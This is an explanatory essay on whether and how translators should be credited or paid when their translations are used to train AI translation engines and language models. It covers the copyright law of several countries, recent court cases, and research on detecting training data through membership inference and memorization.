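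ITI and CIOL want AI developers to disclose where their multilingual training data comes from, including whether it includes professional translations and translation memories. They also want standard metadata that can mark a translation as "not available" for training, and credit and payment for translators whose work developers use. Confidentiality is another concern, and the copyright owner's permission wouldn't resolve it, because a legal translation may contain privileged information and a medical one may contain patient data.

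Their proposal to label machine translations and note how much a person checked would also help developers keep machine output out of mined corpora.

ITI and CIOL's demand that attribution survive the training process can't work as written. A model blends what it learns from millions of sentence pairs, so developers can't simply list the translators whose work influenced a given translation. They could, however, record whose translations went into the corpus.

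### The case against paying translators

Moorkens and Lewis accept that royalties would be hard to administer. They argue that a single translator's contribution to a large system is untraceable, and that many people in the industry work part-time or do related tasks rather than translating. Identifying translators in the data could also breach privacy law.

Each translator's contribution is certainly small. In March 2024 TAUS advertised a collection of almost 7.4 billion words in 483 language pairs. In an invented example, a translator who had produced 10 million words over a career would account for one word in 740 of that collection. If a developer paid a million dollars for it, and all the money went to translators in proportion to their words, this translator would receive about $1,350. A 5,000-word job would earn 68 cents. Processing a payment for each job would cost more than the payment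 itself, but an occasional payment for a career's work could be worthwhile if the price of the collection were high enough.

Yamada argues that professional translations are becoming a premium asset, because models degrade when they learn from too much machine-written text. That may be true of specialized fields, but TAUS was offering its collection at more than 95% off what it called the original value, which doesn't suggest that bulk parallel text is scarce.

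A translator's contribution is untraceable partly because agencies typically remove the translator's name from translation memories before reusing them or returning them to clients, even though the standard file formats have room for it. Moorkens and Lewis think a trusted third party could hold the names and administer translators' wishes without exposing personal data. Payment could then depend on what went into the corpus, without anyone having to trace a sentence through the model.

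A second objection is that the client has already paid. This is a good legal answer where a contract clearly assigns the copyright, and clients also have legitimate interests, since a translation memory may contain their confidential information. But the fee reflects what the translation is worth to that client, not its value as training data. Moorkens and Lewis (2019), in *Copyright and the re-use of translation as data*, observe that the first translation may be costly while later uses are very cheap. The buyer keeps that difference. *Licensing and Usage Rights of Language Data in Machine Translation* (2023) describes a continuing controversy over whether authors and translators should be paid extra for such unplanned uses. The objection also doesn't apply to volunteers, who weren't paid.

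Others defend training on the ground that open models benefit the public. Yamada partly agrees. Anyone can download OPUS-MT or NLLB-200, including speakers of small languages and aid workers, so translators have arguably contributed to a shared resource, whereas a company that sells access to a closed model profits privately from the same work. This distinction is not entirely clear, since Yamada groups NLLB with the work of universities and nonprofits, although Meta built it. Free translation can also take work away from translators, whoever provides it. Openness gives translators a good reason to agree to the reuse of their work and makes refusal harder to justify, but it doesn't mean that they have agreed, so they still have to be asked.

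### Contract clauses and collective licenses

Yamada proposes that standard translation contracts contain a separate clause on AI training, stating what use the translator agrees to and how much the translator is paid for it. Professional associations would write the standard contracts. The clause would address the objection that the client has already paid, because both parties would see the price of training when they sign.

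A freelancer who depends on one agency may sign whatever it sends, so a clause would make the terms clearer without giving the translator more choice. The clause also binds only the people who sign it. It could cover the washing machine manual while the agency holds it, but not after the manufacturer has posted it online and a crawler has copied it. For published text, Yamada proposes machine-readable notices specifying whether crawlers may use a translation for training. These notices would have to stay attached to the file, whereas agencies now strip out translators' names. Neither remedy covers translations whose rights were transferred years ago.

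Negotiating together would help with the imbalance. Translators and interpreters have done so on a small scale. Freelance interpreters for public health services in Washington State have a collective agreement on pay, payment deadlines and grievances, and Italian literary translators reached an agreement with publishers. But translators are scattered across many countries and rarely meet, and some of those Moorkens surveyed believed that competition law forbids freelancers from fixing prices together.

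Collective licensing would go further. In music, societies such as ASCAP in the US and JASRAC in Japan license many members' works together and share out the income. Yamada suggests a similar body, a data trust, for translation memories and post-editing data. Moorkens and Lewis propose a commons that translators would own and run, with rules on who may view, add to, extract from or sell the data. Developers would pay for access. Members could withdraw their contributions, but this wouldn't remove what a trained model had already learned from them.

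Such a body would have costs before it had income, and Moorkens and Lewis expect its members or donors to cover them. They suggest FIT, whose associations have about 80,000 members, as a natural founder. They acknowledge that the benefits of the commons are clearer than how to set it up and control it.

Neither proposal describes an existing licensing scheme that pays translators for training use. Translation buyers, not translators, controlled the two large pools of translation data that Moorkens and Lewis name, MyMemory and the TAUS Data Cloud. Yamada wrote in 2026 that translators have some bargaining power as suppliers of good human data, but no institution through which to use that power.

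The comparison with music also has a weak point. A collecting society can license songs because songwriters still hold the rights they give it, but most commercial translators have already assigned theirs to a client or agency and would have few to place in a trust. Book translators are better placed, since publishing contracts often leave them the copyright. For everyone else, contracts would have to change first, and the trust would then start with new translations only.

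Its income would also depend on the law. Where a mining exception or fair use lets developers train on translations without permission, they have little reason to buy a license, except for unpublished text they can't otherwise get.

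## Is it legal to train on translations without permission?

Training on translations without permission is generally legal in Japan. EU countries allow it for research, and for commercial purposes unless the rights holder has objected in the right form. The UK allows it only for non-commercial research, and in the US it depends on fair use, which judges apply case by case. The leading court cases concern photographs, song lyrics, news articles, books and summaries of court decisions. None involves a translation system, so they apply to translations only by analogy.

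### Copying, sharing, training and output

Building a translation system involves several steps that the law treats separately. A company that wants to train an engine on film subtitles starts by downloading the files and storing the aligned sentences, which is copying. EU law gives authors control over almost every kind of copy, including temporary and partial ones.

If the company then posts the corpus online, as the maintainers of OPUS do with theirs, it also makes the subtitles available to the public. Authors have a separate right to control that, and a rule that allows the copying may not cover the sharing.

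Training makes temporary copies of the sentences, because the program repeatedly loads them into memory. Lawyers disagree about whether the finished model is itself a copy. In *A Legal Perspective on Training Models for Natural Language Processing*, Eckart de Castilho, Dore and colleagues examined a simple program that learns to spot names in text. Its model kept at most three consecutive words of the training text, and they thought this was too little to count as a partial copy. Bonadio (2026) similarly argues, in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, that LLMs encode statistical patterns and not protected wording. Both arguments are weaker if a model can reproduce whole training sentences.

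A translation engine usually outputs a version of the user's own text, unlike a chatbot that recites a chapter of a novel on request. If a user pastes in a page of a French novel, the English output may infringe the novelist's right to authorize translations. It infringes the rights of translators whose work is in the training data only if it repeats a protected part of their wording, which users have little reason to ask for. Translators therefore have a stronger legal complaint about the copying of their work before training than about the engine's output.

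### The EU's two exceptions

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data" to generate information such as patterns. Article 3 lets research organizations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries, copy works to mine them for scientific research. Rights holders can't opt out of this exception, and a contract clause that forbids the mining has no effect.

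Article 4 lets anyone copy works for mining, for any purpose, unless the rights holders have reserved their rights. For works publicly available online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Both articles require lawful access to the work. Both also apply to the database right, so the maker of a protected translation memory can't use that right to block mining that the articles allow.

Some lawyers doubt that the EU's text and data mining (TDM) exceptions were meant for generative AI. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of copyright scholars, notes that the EU adopted them before tools like ChatGPT were publicly available. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?*, the EU's 2024 AI Act seemed to settle the matter because it refers to the exceptions in connection with generative models and requires their developers to respect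 opt-outs. But The IPKat's *TDM exceptions don’t allow all unlicensed AI development* (2025) argues that the exceptions have limits that developers overlook.

This doubt matters less for a dedicated translation system. Chatbots that write essays were hard to foresee in 2019, but by then researchers had been extracting statistical patterns from parallel text for three decades, and Google Translate already used neural networks. If mining covers any kind of model training, it should cover training a translation system.

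### Who can opt out, and how

Only a rights holder can reserve rights under Article 4. A freelancer who has assigned the copyright in a translated manual can't reserve them, but the manufacturer that owns the text can. If a subtitler kept the copyright in the subtitles, both the subtitler and the studio that owns the script can reserve their rights.

In practice, the person who runs the website usually decides whether to reserve the text on it. The most common machine-readable notice is robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a site to avoid. Only the site's operator can edit it, so a volunteer on OpenSubtitles.org cannot. The notice covers only the copy on that site, so a reservation on a manufacturer's page does not cover a reseller's copy of the same manual. Newer standards such as the TDM Reservation Protocol and C2PA, which Yamada wants translators to attach routinely to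 their work, are meant to make reservations more precise.

Courts have been strict about the form of opt-out notices. In October 2024 the Amsterdam District Court decided a case between HowardsHome, a news-monitoring company, and publishers including DPG Media. The publishers had blocked some AI crawlers by name, but the court did not accept this as a valid reservation of rights against HowardsHome. The Finnish law firm Hannes Snellman calls this a strict approach to opt-outs.

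Opt-outs also came too late for much of the existing data. EU countries had until June 2021 to adopt the directive, and the crawls behind CCMatrix ended in February 2020. Before then, a developer in a country without its own mining rule could rely mainly on a narrow exception for temporary copies. Eckart de Castilho and colleagues thought this exception might cover conversion and training if the program automatically deleted its copies afterwards. A corpus that people store and reuse for years doesn't meet that condition. Article 4 may cover the new copy a developer makes by downloading CCMatrix today, but the file doesn't record which websites have since opted out.

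It is also unclear whether fan-made subtitles count as lawfully accessible. The directive's preamble says that lawful access includes content that is freely available online, and anyone can download these files. But the studio may never have authorized the subtitles, and the directive doesn't say what happens when someone posts a work without permission.

Both exceptions let a developer make and keep copies of a corpus, but not publish it. A company could therefore be allowed to train on ten million subtitle lines but not to publish them. OPUS needs another legal basis for sharing texts, such as an open license or the absence of copyright.

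The European Copyright Society wants the European Commission to find a way to compensate authors for the use of their work in training, such as a legal right to remuneration. A payment scheme could in principle reach everyone whose work developers use, including people an opt-out doesn't help because they no longer hold rights or don't know how to use them. But it would run into the difficulties with tracing and paying individual translators that Moorkens and Lewis describe.

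### Two German cases

Robert Kneschke, a photographer, sued LAION, a German nonprofit that published a dataset of almost six billion pairs of images and captions. LAION had taken the links and captions from a web crawl, downloaded each picture, and used software to check whether the caption matched it. The Hamburg Regional Court ruled in September 2024 that Germany's version of the research exception covered LAION's download of his photograph.

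Web mining builds a parallel corpus in much the same way that LAION built its image dataset. LAION's software compared each picture with its caption and kept the pair if they were similar enough, and CCMatrix's software did the same with pairs of sentences. If comparing pictures with captions counts as text and data mining, then matching sentences does too.

In December 2025 the appeals court in Hamburg upheld the result and held that the commercial exception applied too. The photo agency's terms of use prohibited automated programs, but only in ordinary English, and the court was not convinced that software could have read such a notice in 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's highest civil court. By this reasoning, a line like "no AI training" at the foot of a translated web page may have had no effect in 2021 but might well have one now, because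 LLMs can read it.

The case doesn't help much in deciding whether it is legal to share a parallel corpus, because LAION distributed only links to the pictures. A parallel corpus contains the sentences themselves and would be useless for training without them.

In the other case, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine well-known German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT reproduced largely word for word in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that the lyrics were present in the model's parameters and that this was copying. The mining exception didn't apply, because it allows copies for the purpose of analysis, and a model that stores the lyrics goes beyond that. The court also held OpenAI, not the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the output. It was a first-instance ruling, so higher courts may disagree.

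The Munich ruling matters for translation systems mainly if they memorize their training text, which is more likely when the text is repeated. The same lyrics to a popular song appear on hundreds of websites, while most sentences in a translation memory appear once or a few times. But some translations, such as Bible verses or the subtitles of a famous film, appear many times in the corpora. A developer whose engine can reproduce them would be in a position closer to OpenAI's than one whose engine has learned only that a verb of going takes *minne*.

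### The first case at the EU's highest court

Like Company, which runs several Hungarian news portals, sued Google, claiming that Google had trained its chatbot Gemini on the portals' articles and that Gemini had reproduced them in its answers. The Budapest court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union four questions, including whether training on press articles infringes the publishers' right to control copying and whether the mining exception allows it.

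On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion, which advises the Court of Justice of the European Union before it decides. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised the judges to reject both training questions as inadmissible. There was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. Szpunar also thought that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the use that publishers' special right covers.

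The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) discusses the training questions anyway, but warns that some of its views are provisional. Szpunar thinks training an LLM on protected works involves copying them, which contradicts Bonadio's main argument. Bonadio's fallback position is that Article 4 permits the copying unless the rights holder has validly opted out.

Szpunar checks the mining exception against the three-step test, an international limit on copyright exceptions. An exception must be confined to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the rights holder. Szpunar concludes that this test doesn't call for a different reading of the mining exception. This suggests that Article 4 can cover LLM training. If so, a translation model would be an easier case.

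The case is still under deliberation, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. If the judges follow the advice on admissibility, the judgment will clarify how chatbots may use news articles in their answers but leave the legality of training for a later case.

### Japan's rule for works that nobody reads

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets people use a work without permission when they don't intend to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. Someone who watches a subtitled film enjoys the subtitles in this sense, but a program that counts how often one word follows another in them doesn't. The use must not go beyond what its purpose requires or unreasonably harm the copyright holder's interests.

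An exception in Japanese copyright law lets developers train on a parallel corpus without permission, whether or not the purpose is commercial, and there is no statutory opt-out. The exception also covers more than copying, so developers can generally pass a corpus on to others who will use it for analysis. The EU's exceptions don't go that far.

Yamada calls what Article 30-4 allows "appropriation without consumption". Copyright traditionally protects authors against people who read or sell their work without paying. Translators' complaint about AI is instead that developers extract something valuable from a translation without anyone reading it, which is the reason Article 30-4 allows the use. Yamada also objects that translators in Japan have almost no way to find out whether a developer used their work, and calls the regime "especially extractive" compared with those of the EU and the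 US.

One argument for the rule is that copyright doesn't cover a translator's style or terminology. Human translators learn these from each other's published work without asking, and a training program learns similar things without taking readers away from the translation. If the engine later reproduces someone's wording, ordinary copyright law applies to that output. The rule also gives a university team working on Ainu, an indigenous language of northern Japan, the same clear permission as a large company, and small teams would find it hardest to negotiate licenses.

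This is a good defense of the rule as copyright law, but it doesn't answer Yamada's main complaint, which is economic. An engine that learns from translators can serve every customer in the market at almost no cost per page, whereas a person who learns from them adds only one more translator. Yamada proposes keeping the general permission and adding an opt-out, a duty of transparency and clearer guidance on the proviso.

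The proviso may already protect some owners of translation data. Japanese government guidance from 2024 cites the market for databases compiled for information analysis as an example of the interests the proviso protects. TAUS sells parallel text for that purpose, so a developer who copied its collection without paying would have trouble relying on Article 30-4. An individual translator who sells no such database is in a much weaker position.

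Under the guidance, the exception also doesn't apply when a developer trains a model further on a few works by one creator in order to reproduce the creative expression those works share, because that use counts as having a purpose of enjoyment. This might help a well-known literary translator if someone used their published novels to build an imitation. But the translator would have to own the rights, prove that the books were in the training data, and show that the imitation goes beyond style.

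### Fair use in the United States

US law has no exception for text mining. A developer who copies without permission has to rely on fair use, and a court decides by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the developer copied, and the effect on the market for it.

The fair use factors don't all favor the same side when applied to a translation corpus. Under the first factor, courts ask whether the use is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose. A developer would say that the translator wrote a washing machine manual for people who wash clothes, while the translation engine uses it to learn how the two languages correspond. A translator would reply that the engine and the manual both exist so that people can read a foreign text.

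The nature of the work favors the developer if the texts are manuals, because courts protect factual writing less strongly, and favors the owner if they are novels or film dialogue. The amount copied is the entire work, but US courts have excused complete copying where the public never sees the full copies. In 2015 an appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of books so that people could search them and see short snippets.

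The market factor is the hardest. A translator loses work when clients switch to an engine, but that isn't the same as losing sales of the text that the developer copied. A client may use an engine for next year's toaster manual without reducing the value of the copied translation of last year's washing machine manual.

An engine can directly harm a translation that it may have been trained on by competing with it for readers. Someone who wants to read a Spanish novel in English normally has to buy the published translation, but can now run the Spanish text through an engine instead. A chatbot can't replace an English novel in this way without copying it, because there is no other text from which to produce a version of that novel. Courts would need evidence of the size of this harm, since readers may still prefer the human translation, and anyone who machine-translates a whole novel may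 infringe the novelist's rights.

### Books or headnotes?

Two judges in California ruled in June 2025 that training LLMs on books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found the training highly transformative and compared the authors' fear of competing books to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. But he held that fair use did not cover Anthropic's central library of pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book.

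In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors who sued hadn't produced enough evidence of harm to the market for their books. He rejected the comparison between training AI and teaching schoolchildren to write, and suggested that authors in other cases could win by showing that large numbers of AI-generated books had reduced demand for theirs.

Alsup and Chhabria disagree about whether competition from new text counts as harm, which is the key question for translation. On Alsup's view, an engine that never repeats a translator's sentences does no relevant harm, however many jobs it takes. Chhabria thinks such competition can count, and translators might have better evidence of it than novelists because the engine produces the same kind of product for the same customers.

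*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* had the opposite outcome. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. Ross, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. According to Judge Montgomery-Reeves in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), a contractor produced Ross's training data by writing about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labeled by how well they answered it. The contractor's staff turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions. The passages labeled best were usually the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

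Ross trained on 100,000 to 150,000 pairs of questions and passages, many based on matches that Westlaw's editors had made. This is supervised learning from other people's work, much like training on a translation memory.

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, rejected Ross's fair use defense in February 2025. According to Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, he decided the first and fourth factors for Thomson Reuters and the other two for Ross. He found the use not transformative because copying the headnotes had given Ross a shortcut to a rival product, Claims Journal reported in *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). He also counted harm to a potential market for AI training data against Ross.

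In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag (2025) criticizes Judge Bibas for treating the fourth fair use factor as the most important, which the Supreme Court no longer does. But Sag accepts that the finding on that factor may be reasonable, because Ross openly meant to replace Westlaw.

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision, in the first ruling by a US appeals court on AI training. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and found that Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose, to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross had advertised against Westlaw at comparable prices, and some law firms had switched to Ross.

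The ruling may also make it easier to show that a translation is original. Westlaw's editors had to be accurate and generally followed the language of the opinions they summarized, yet the court found the 2,243 headnotes at issue creative enough for copyright. A translator is similarly tied to a source text but usually has more choice of words. Copyright still wouldn't protect *Minne olet menossa?*, because the merger doctrine excludes wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied that doctrine to the headnotes. If so, the same mistake could give owners of translation memories control over very ordinary sentences.

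Ross's system was not generative, since it only returned passages from existing court opinions. Developers of LLMs can say that their models create something new, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court made a point of distinguishing generative AI cases. Lawyers still expect the parties in pending AI lawsuits to test the court's reasoning. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) argues on behalf of copyright owners that this reasoning also threatens generative AI companies.

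A translation engine is generative in the technical sense, but its output is much more constrained than a chatbot's because it has to preserve the meaning of the user's text, and there are often only a few good ways to do that. Like Ross's engine, it doesn't normally show users any of its training text, but that didn't win Ross the case because the court looked at what the product was for.

*Ross* is therefore the closer analogy when a rival trains its engine on an agency's translation memories. Both companies sell translations to the same clients, and the agency may train its own engine on the same memories, as Thomson Reuters did with its headnotes. Companies like TAUS already sell such data, so the harm to a market for training data isn't hypothetical. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* are closer for a general LLM that was trained partly on translated web pages from a crawl and also writes code and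 answers questions. A dedicated engine trained on volunteer subtitles falls in between because it competes with professional subtitlers, but the volunteers who wrote its training text weren't selling anything.

The *Ross* ruling binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, while the two California rulings bind no other judge. Few translators could rely on any of these rulings soon, because US authors must register a work before suing, and only owners who registered in time can claim the fixed damages that make such lawsuits worthwhile. Thomson Reuters had registered Westlaw, but freelance translators rarely register a translated manual.

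### Literary translators join a lawsuit

Literary translators are the exception, because they often keep their copyright and their publishers often register the books. The American Literary Translators Association (ALTA) announced on 18 November 2026 that it had joined 11 other organizations in an amicus brief (a submission from someone who isn't a party to the case) supporting the authors who are suing OpenAI and Microsoft.

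The brief argues that market harm extends beyond book authors and that AI translation tools threaten literary translators' livelihoods. It warns that translators could become mainly editors of LLM output, which would "fundamentally change the nature" of the work. ALTA's executive director, Katrine Øgaard Jensen, compares a literary translation to a cover song and asks readers to imagine Jimi Hendrix correcting an AI cover of Bob Dylan's "All Along the Watchtower" instead of recording his own famous version.

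This argument concerns the fourth factor, and it fits Chhabria's approach much better than Alsup's. But it describes harm to a profession, and a court would want to know about harm to the market for copyrighted translations. Sales figures showing that readers or publishers choose machine translations over existing human ones would be more persuasive than the fear, however justified, that the work will become duller. The brief can still matter, because the authors suing OpenAI write books in their original language and might not raise translation at all.

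### The United Kingdom

The UK has allowed copying for text and data analysis since 2014, but only for non-commercial research by someone with lawful access to the work. A researcher can't hand the copies to anyone else without the owner's permission, so the exception doesn't cover releasing a public corpus. A company that trains a commercial engine in the UK needs a license.

In December 2024 the government opened the consultation that ITI and CIOL answered, proposing a broader exception with an opt-out, similar to Article 4 in the EU. Many authors and musicians opposed the proposal. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option, and the 2014 rule remains in force.

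Companies can avoid the UK rule by training elsewhere. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over an image generator but dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in the UK. The High Court ruled in November 2025 that the model was not an infringing copy, because it doesn't store the pictures it learned from. A week later, the Munich court reached the opposite conclusion about the lyrics in OpenAI's model. The rulings differ partly because GEMA could show the model reproducing specific works, and such evidence would matter in the same way for a translation engine. Getty received permission to appeal.

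### One subtitle corpus under each set of rules

Suppose a developer copies ten million English–Finnish subtitle pairs that volunteers uploaded to a public website. Neither the studios nor the volunteers gave permission, and the site has no machine-readable notice against data mining. The developer trains a translation engine on the pairs and wants to post the corpus for others to use.

| Where and who | Copying and training | Posting the corpus | What could change the answer |
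|---|---|---|---|
| EU, university research | Allowed under Article 3 | Not covered by the exception | A ruling that unauthorized subtitles aren't lawfully accessible |
| EU, company | Allowed under Article 4 | Not covered by the exception | A valid opt-out, or an engine that recites the subtitles |
| Japan, anyone | Generally allowed | Generally allowed if recipients use it for analysis | Proof of unreasonable harm, for example if the same corpus is on sale for training |
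| US, company | Unsettled, with a reasonable fair use argument | Harder to defend, because people can read the files | Evidence that the engine replaces paid subtitles |
| UK, university research | Allowed if non-commercial | Needs permission | A new exception |
| UK, company | Needs permission | Needs permission | A new exception, or training in another country |

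## Can anyone tell whether a translation was used in training?

A license that forbids training is of little use unless the owner of the text can show that somebody broke it. The same is true of an opt-out notice on a website, and of a contract that lets an agency reuse a translation memory but not train on it. Szpunar's advice in the Like Company case was based partly on the lack of such proof. Developers seldom publish their training data, so an owner usually has to infer its contents from how the system behaves.

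Membership inference tests whether a given example was in a model's training data. It mostly fails for a single sentence. It works better for large collections and for text that occurs many times in a corpus, but even then the tester needs a good comparison.

### Testing a translation engine from outside

Hisamoto, Post and Duh (2019) set up the problem as a game with three players in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. A provider trains a translation engine on secret data and lets others send it sentences. A tester has a German sentence and a person's English translation of it, and wants to know whether the provider trained on the pair. A referee, who exists only in the experiment, knows the answer.

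The provider trained its engine on 10.1 million sentence pairs from five subcorpora, including Europarl and two collections of crawled web pages. From each subcorpus, the referee picked 5,000 pairs that were in the training data and 5,000 that had been held out, for a total of 50,000 probes. A tester who guessed at random whether each pair was used in training would be right half the time. The tester could submit each German sentence once and saw only the English translation.

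To find out how an engine translates sentences it has trained on, the tester built ten shadow models, engines that imitate the provider's, from 5.6 million pairs of similar text. The tester knew which probes each shadow model had trained on, and so could train a classifier to tell those probes from the rest. The classifier used the overlap between the shadow model's output and the human translation, measured in shared sequences of one to four words and in BLEU. The tester then applied the classifier to the provider's engine.

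Five kinds of classifier got between 49.9% and 50.4% of the probes right, no better than chance. Adding the engine's own confidence score didn't help, and neither did adding a quality estimation model or BERT, a neural language model that read both English versions. Even on shadow models held back for checking, the classifiers never got above 51.2%, so the failure doesn't come from a mismatch between the tester's engines and the provider's.

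Hisamoto and colleagues then let the tester judge groups of 500 sentences, each either entirely from the training data or entirely from outside it. This raised accuracy to between 62% and 70% on the shadow models, but accuracy on the provider's engine stayed at 50% to 52% because the classifiers labeled almost every group as training data. The provider's engine translated better than the shadow models, with a BLEU score of 42.6 against 38.6, and the classifiers associated better translations with training data.

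After Hisamoto and colleagues subtracted the average difference in BLEU, two of the five classifiers reached 59% and 61% accuracy, while the others stayed at 50% to 52%. They call this a strong result for the tester, which seems generous because the probes make only 100 groups of 500. At that size, 61% means 61 correct answers where guessing would give about 50, plus or minus five. They also estimate that a company that promises to keep clients' data private might need a test that is right more than 90% of the time.

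### Why a close match proves little

An engine can reproduce a translation without having trained on it. One trained only on other people's subtitles could still produce *Minne olet menossa?* Better engines will more often match translations that were not in their training data. An engine may also translate a training sentence quite differently from the person who supplied the translation, because one pair among ten million changes the engine's internal numbers only slightly.

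Hisamoto and colleagues also tried 20,000 pairs from sources that the provider hadn't used, including the Koran. One classifier correctly labeled 94% of the Koran pairs as absent from the training data. But the engine tended to translate such unfamiliar text badly, and the classifier probably detected the poor match between the engine's output and the existing translation. It would therefore also label a translation as absent if the provider had trained on it but the engine hadn't learned it well.

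A fair test would compare the engine with a copy that differs only in never having seen the pair. Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023), in *Memorisation Cartography*, did something close to this for five million sentence pairs, a million each from English into German, Dutch, French, Spanish and Italian. For each language they trained 40 models on random halves of the data, so about 20 models had seen any given pair and 20 hadn't. They defined the memorization of a translation $y$ of a sentence $x$ as

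$$M(x,y) = p_{\text{seen}}(y \mid x) - p_{\text{unseen}}(y \mid x)$$

where each $p$ is the probability per token that the models in that group gave to the human translation, on average.

One English sentence contains the phrase "our little adventure up in Alaska", but its Dutch translation has only "we were in Alaska". Models trained on this pair gave the Dutch a probability of 0.80, and the others gave it 0.22, so $M$ is 0.58. For a literal translation of an instruction about empty rows and columns, the probabilities were 0.85 and 0.55. $M$ is only 0.30 in this case because models could largely predict the translation without having trained on it.

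The most memorized pairs tended to be long, contain rare words, or have a translation that departed slightly from the source, for instance by leaving out a name. The models didn't memorize pairs whose two sides were mostly unrelated, because they failed to learn such pairs even after 100 passes through the data.

Free translations were also hard to learn. For "I don't know how she did it, but she did it", one Dutch translator wrote *Geen idee hoe, maar ze deed 't* ("No idea how, but she did it"). This translation scored 0.23 when the model was trained on it and 0.14 when it wasn't. Among 250 English–Dutch pairs the researchers labeled by hand, paraphrases generally scored lower than word-for-word translations on both measures. This is a problem for translators, because free translations have the better claim to originality but may be harder to detect.

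No outsider could run this test on a commercial engine, because it takes dozens of models trained with and without the provider's secret data.

### When an engine repeats its training text

Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Finding Memo*, proposed a test that takes much less computation and needs only the finished engine and the suspected sentence pair. They count a pair as extractively memorized if the engine produces the exact training translation when given no more than the first 75% of the source sentence. They tried this on an English–German engine they had trained on 48.2 million pairs.

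One of those pairs matches "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses" with *Warum in Peru studieren?*, which leaves out the courses. The engine gave this translation from the first four English words alone, which isn't surprising because the German translates those four words correctly. But the engine also gave the same translation for "Why study in Peru? University Courses". When the researchers changed the first word, so that the sentence began "You study in Peru?", the Spanish courses reappeared as *Spanischkurse*. The engine could translate the phrase and left it out only when the sentence began like the faulty training pair.

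In a sample of 208,242 training pairs, the engine had memorized 520, or 0.25%:

| Times the pair occurs in the corpus | Pairs tested | Memorized | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 174 | 0.17% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 317 | 0.32% |
| 3 | 5,381 | 17 | 0.32% |
| 4 | 1,885 | 5 | 0.26% |
| 5 | 976 | 7 | 0.72% |

Raunak and Menezes report a correlation of 0.78 between repetition and memorization, but it is based on these five rows, and the highest share memorized comes from seven sentences. The comparison between pairs that occur once and pairs that occur twice is more reliable, and the share nearly doubles from the first group to the second. Most pairs in the corpus probably occur only once, so the share across the whole corpus is likely to be nearer 0.17%.

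Memorized pairs were mostly of low quality, with formulaic English and faulty German, so an owner of careful translations should expect to find few of them memorized. The faults are good evidence that a translation was used, because another translator is unlikely to make the same mistake, though they don't show whose copy the developer used. When Raunak and Menezes gave Google Translate and Microsoft's Bing the sentences that their own engine had memorized, they got some of the same wrong translations, presumably because all three engines had learned from the same web pages.

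A provider can also remove much of this evidence while improving its product. Putting an exclamation mark before the English sentence changed the translation for 339 of the 520 memorized pairs, and the new translations were much better on average. Further training on them raised the engine's quality score on the memorized sentences from 55 to 69 without hurting its general performance.

### Tests on large language models

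The most common membership tests for LLMs use the probability that the model assigns to each token of a text, since training on a text raises those probabilities. But some texts are easier to predict than others, whether or not the model was trained on them.

The Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit, publishes its OLMo 2 models along with their training data and the order in which the data was used. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used this to rerun a 50-billion-token stage in the training of the smallest model, which has one billion parameters. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to include in the training data. They compared the resulting model with the institute's own, which was trained on the same data apart from the swapped documents.

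Most of their results concern documents that were new to the model, which then trained on them once. Training on a document once raised the probability of its tokens by about 2% on average, relative to its partner, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. The effect is clear overall but rarely identifies a particular document. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unused documents, the main test detected only 3.8% of the used ones.

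If an owner checks 100,000 documents, 200 of which the developer used, the test catches about 8 of the 200 and wrongly flags about 1,000 others, so more than 99% of its flags are false. A refined test with a separate threshold for each kind of document caught 31% of the used documents, though short, formulaic posts from a question-and-answer site were much easier to detect than scientific papers.

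It is far easier to detect training on a collection of documents than on a single one. With 13 matched pairs, a test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents. That test compared the model with an otherwise identical one trained without them, which no outsider has. The test needed only 14 pairs when the comparison model was retrained from the published recipe, but 87 when it was an earlier version of the same model.

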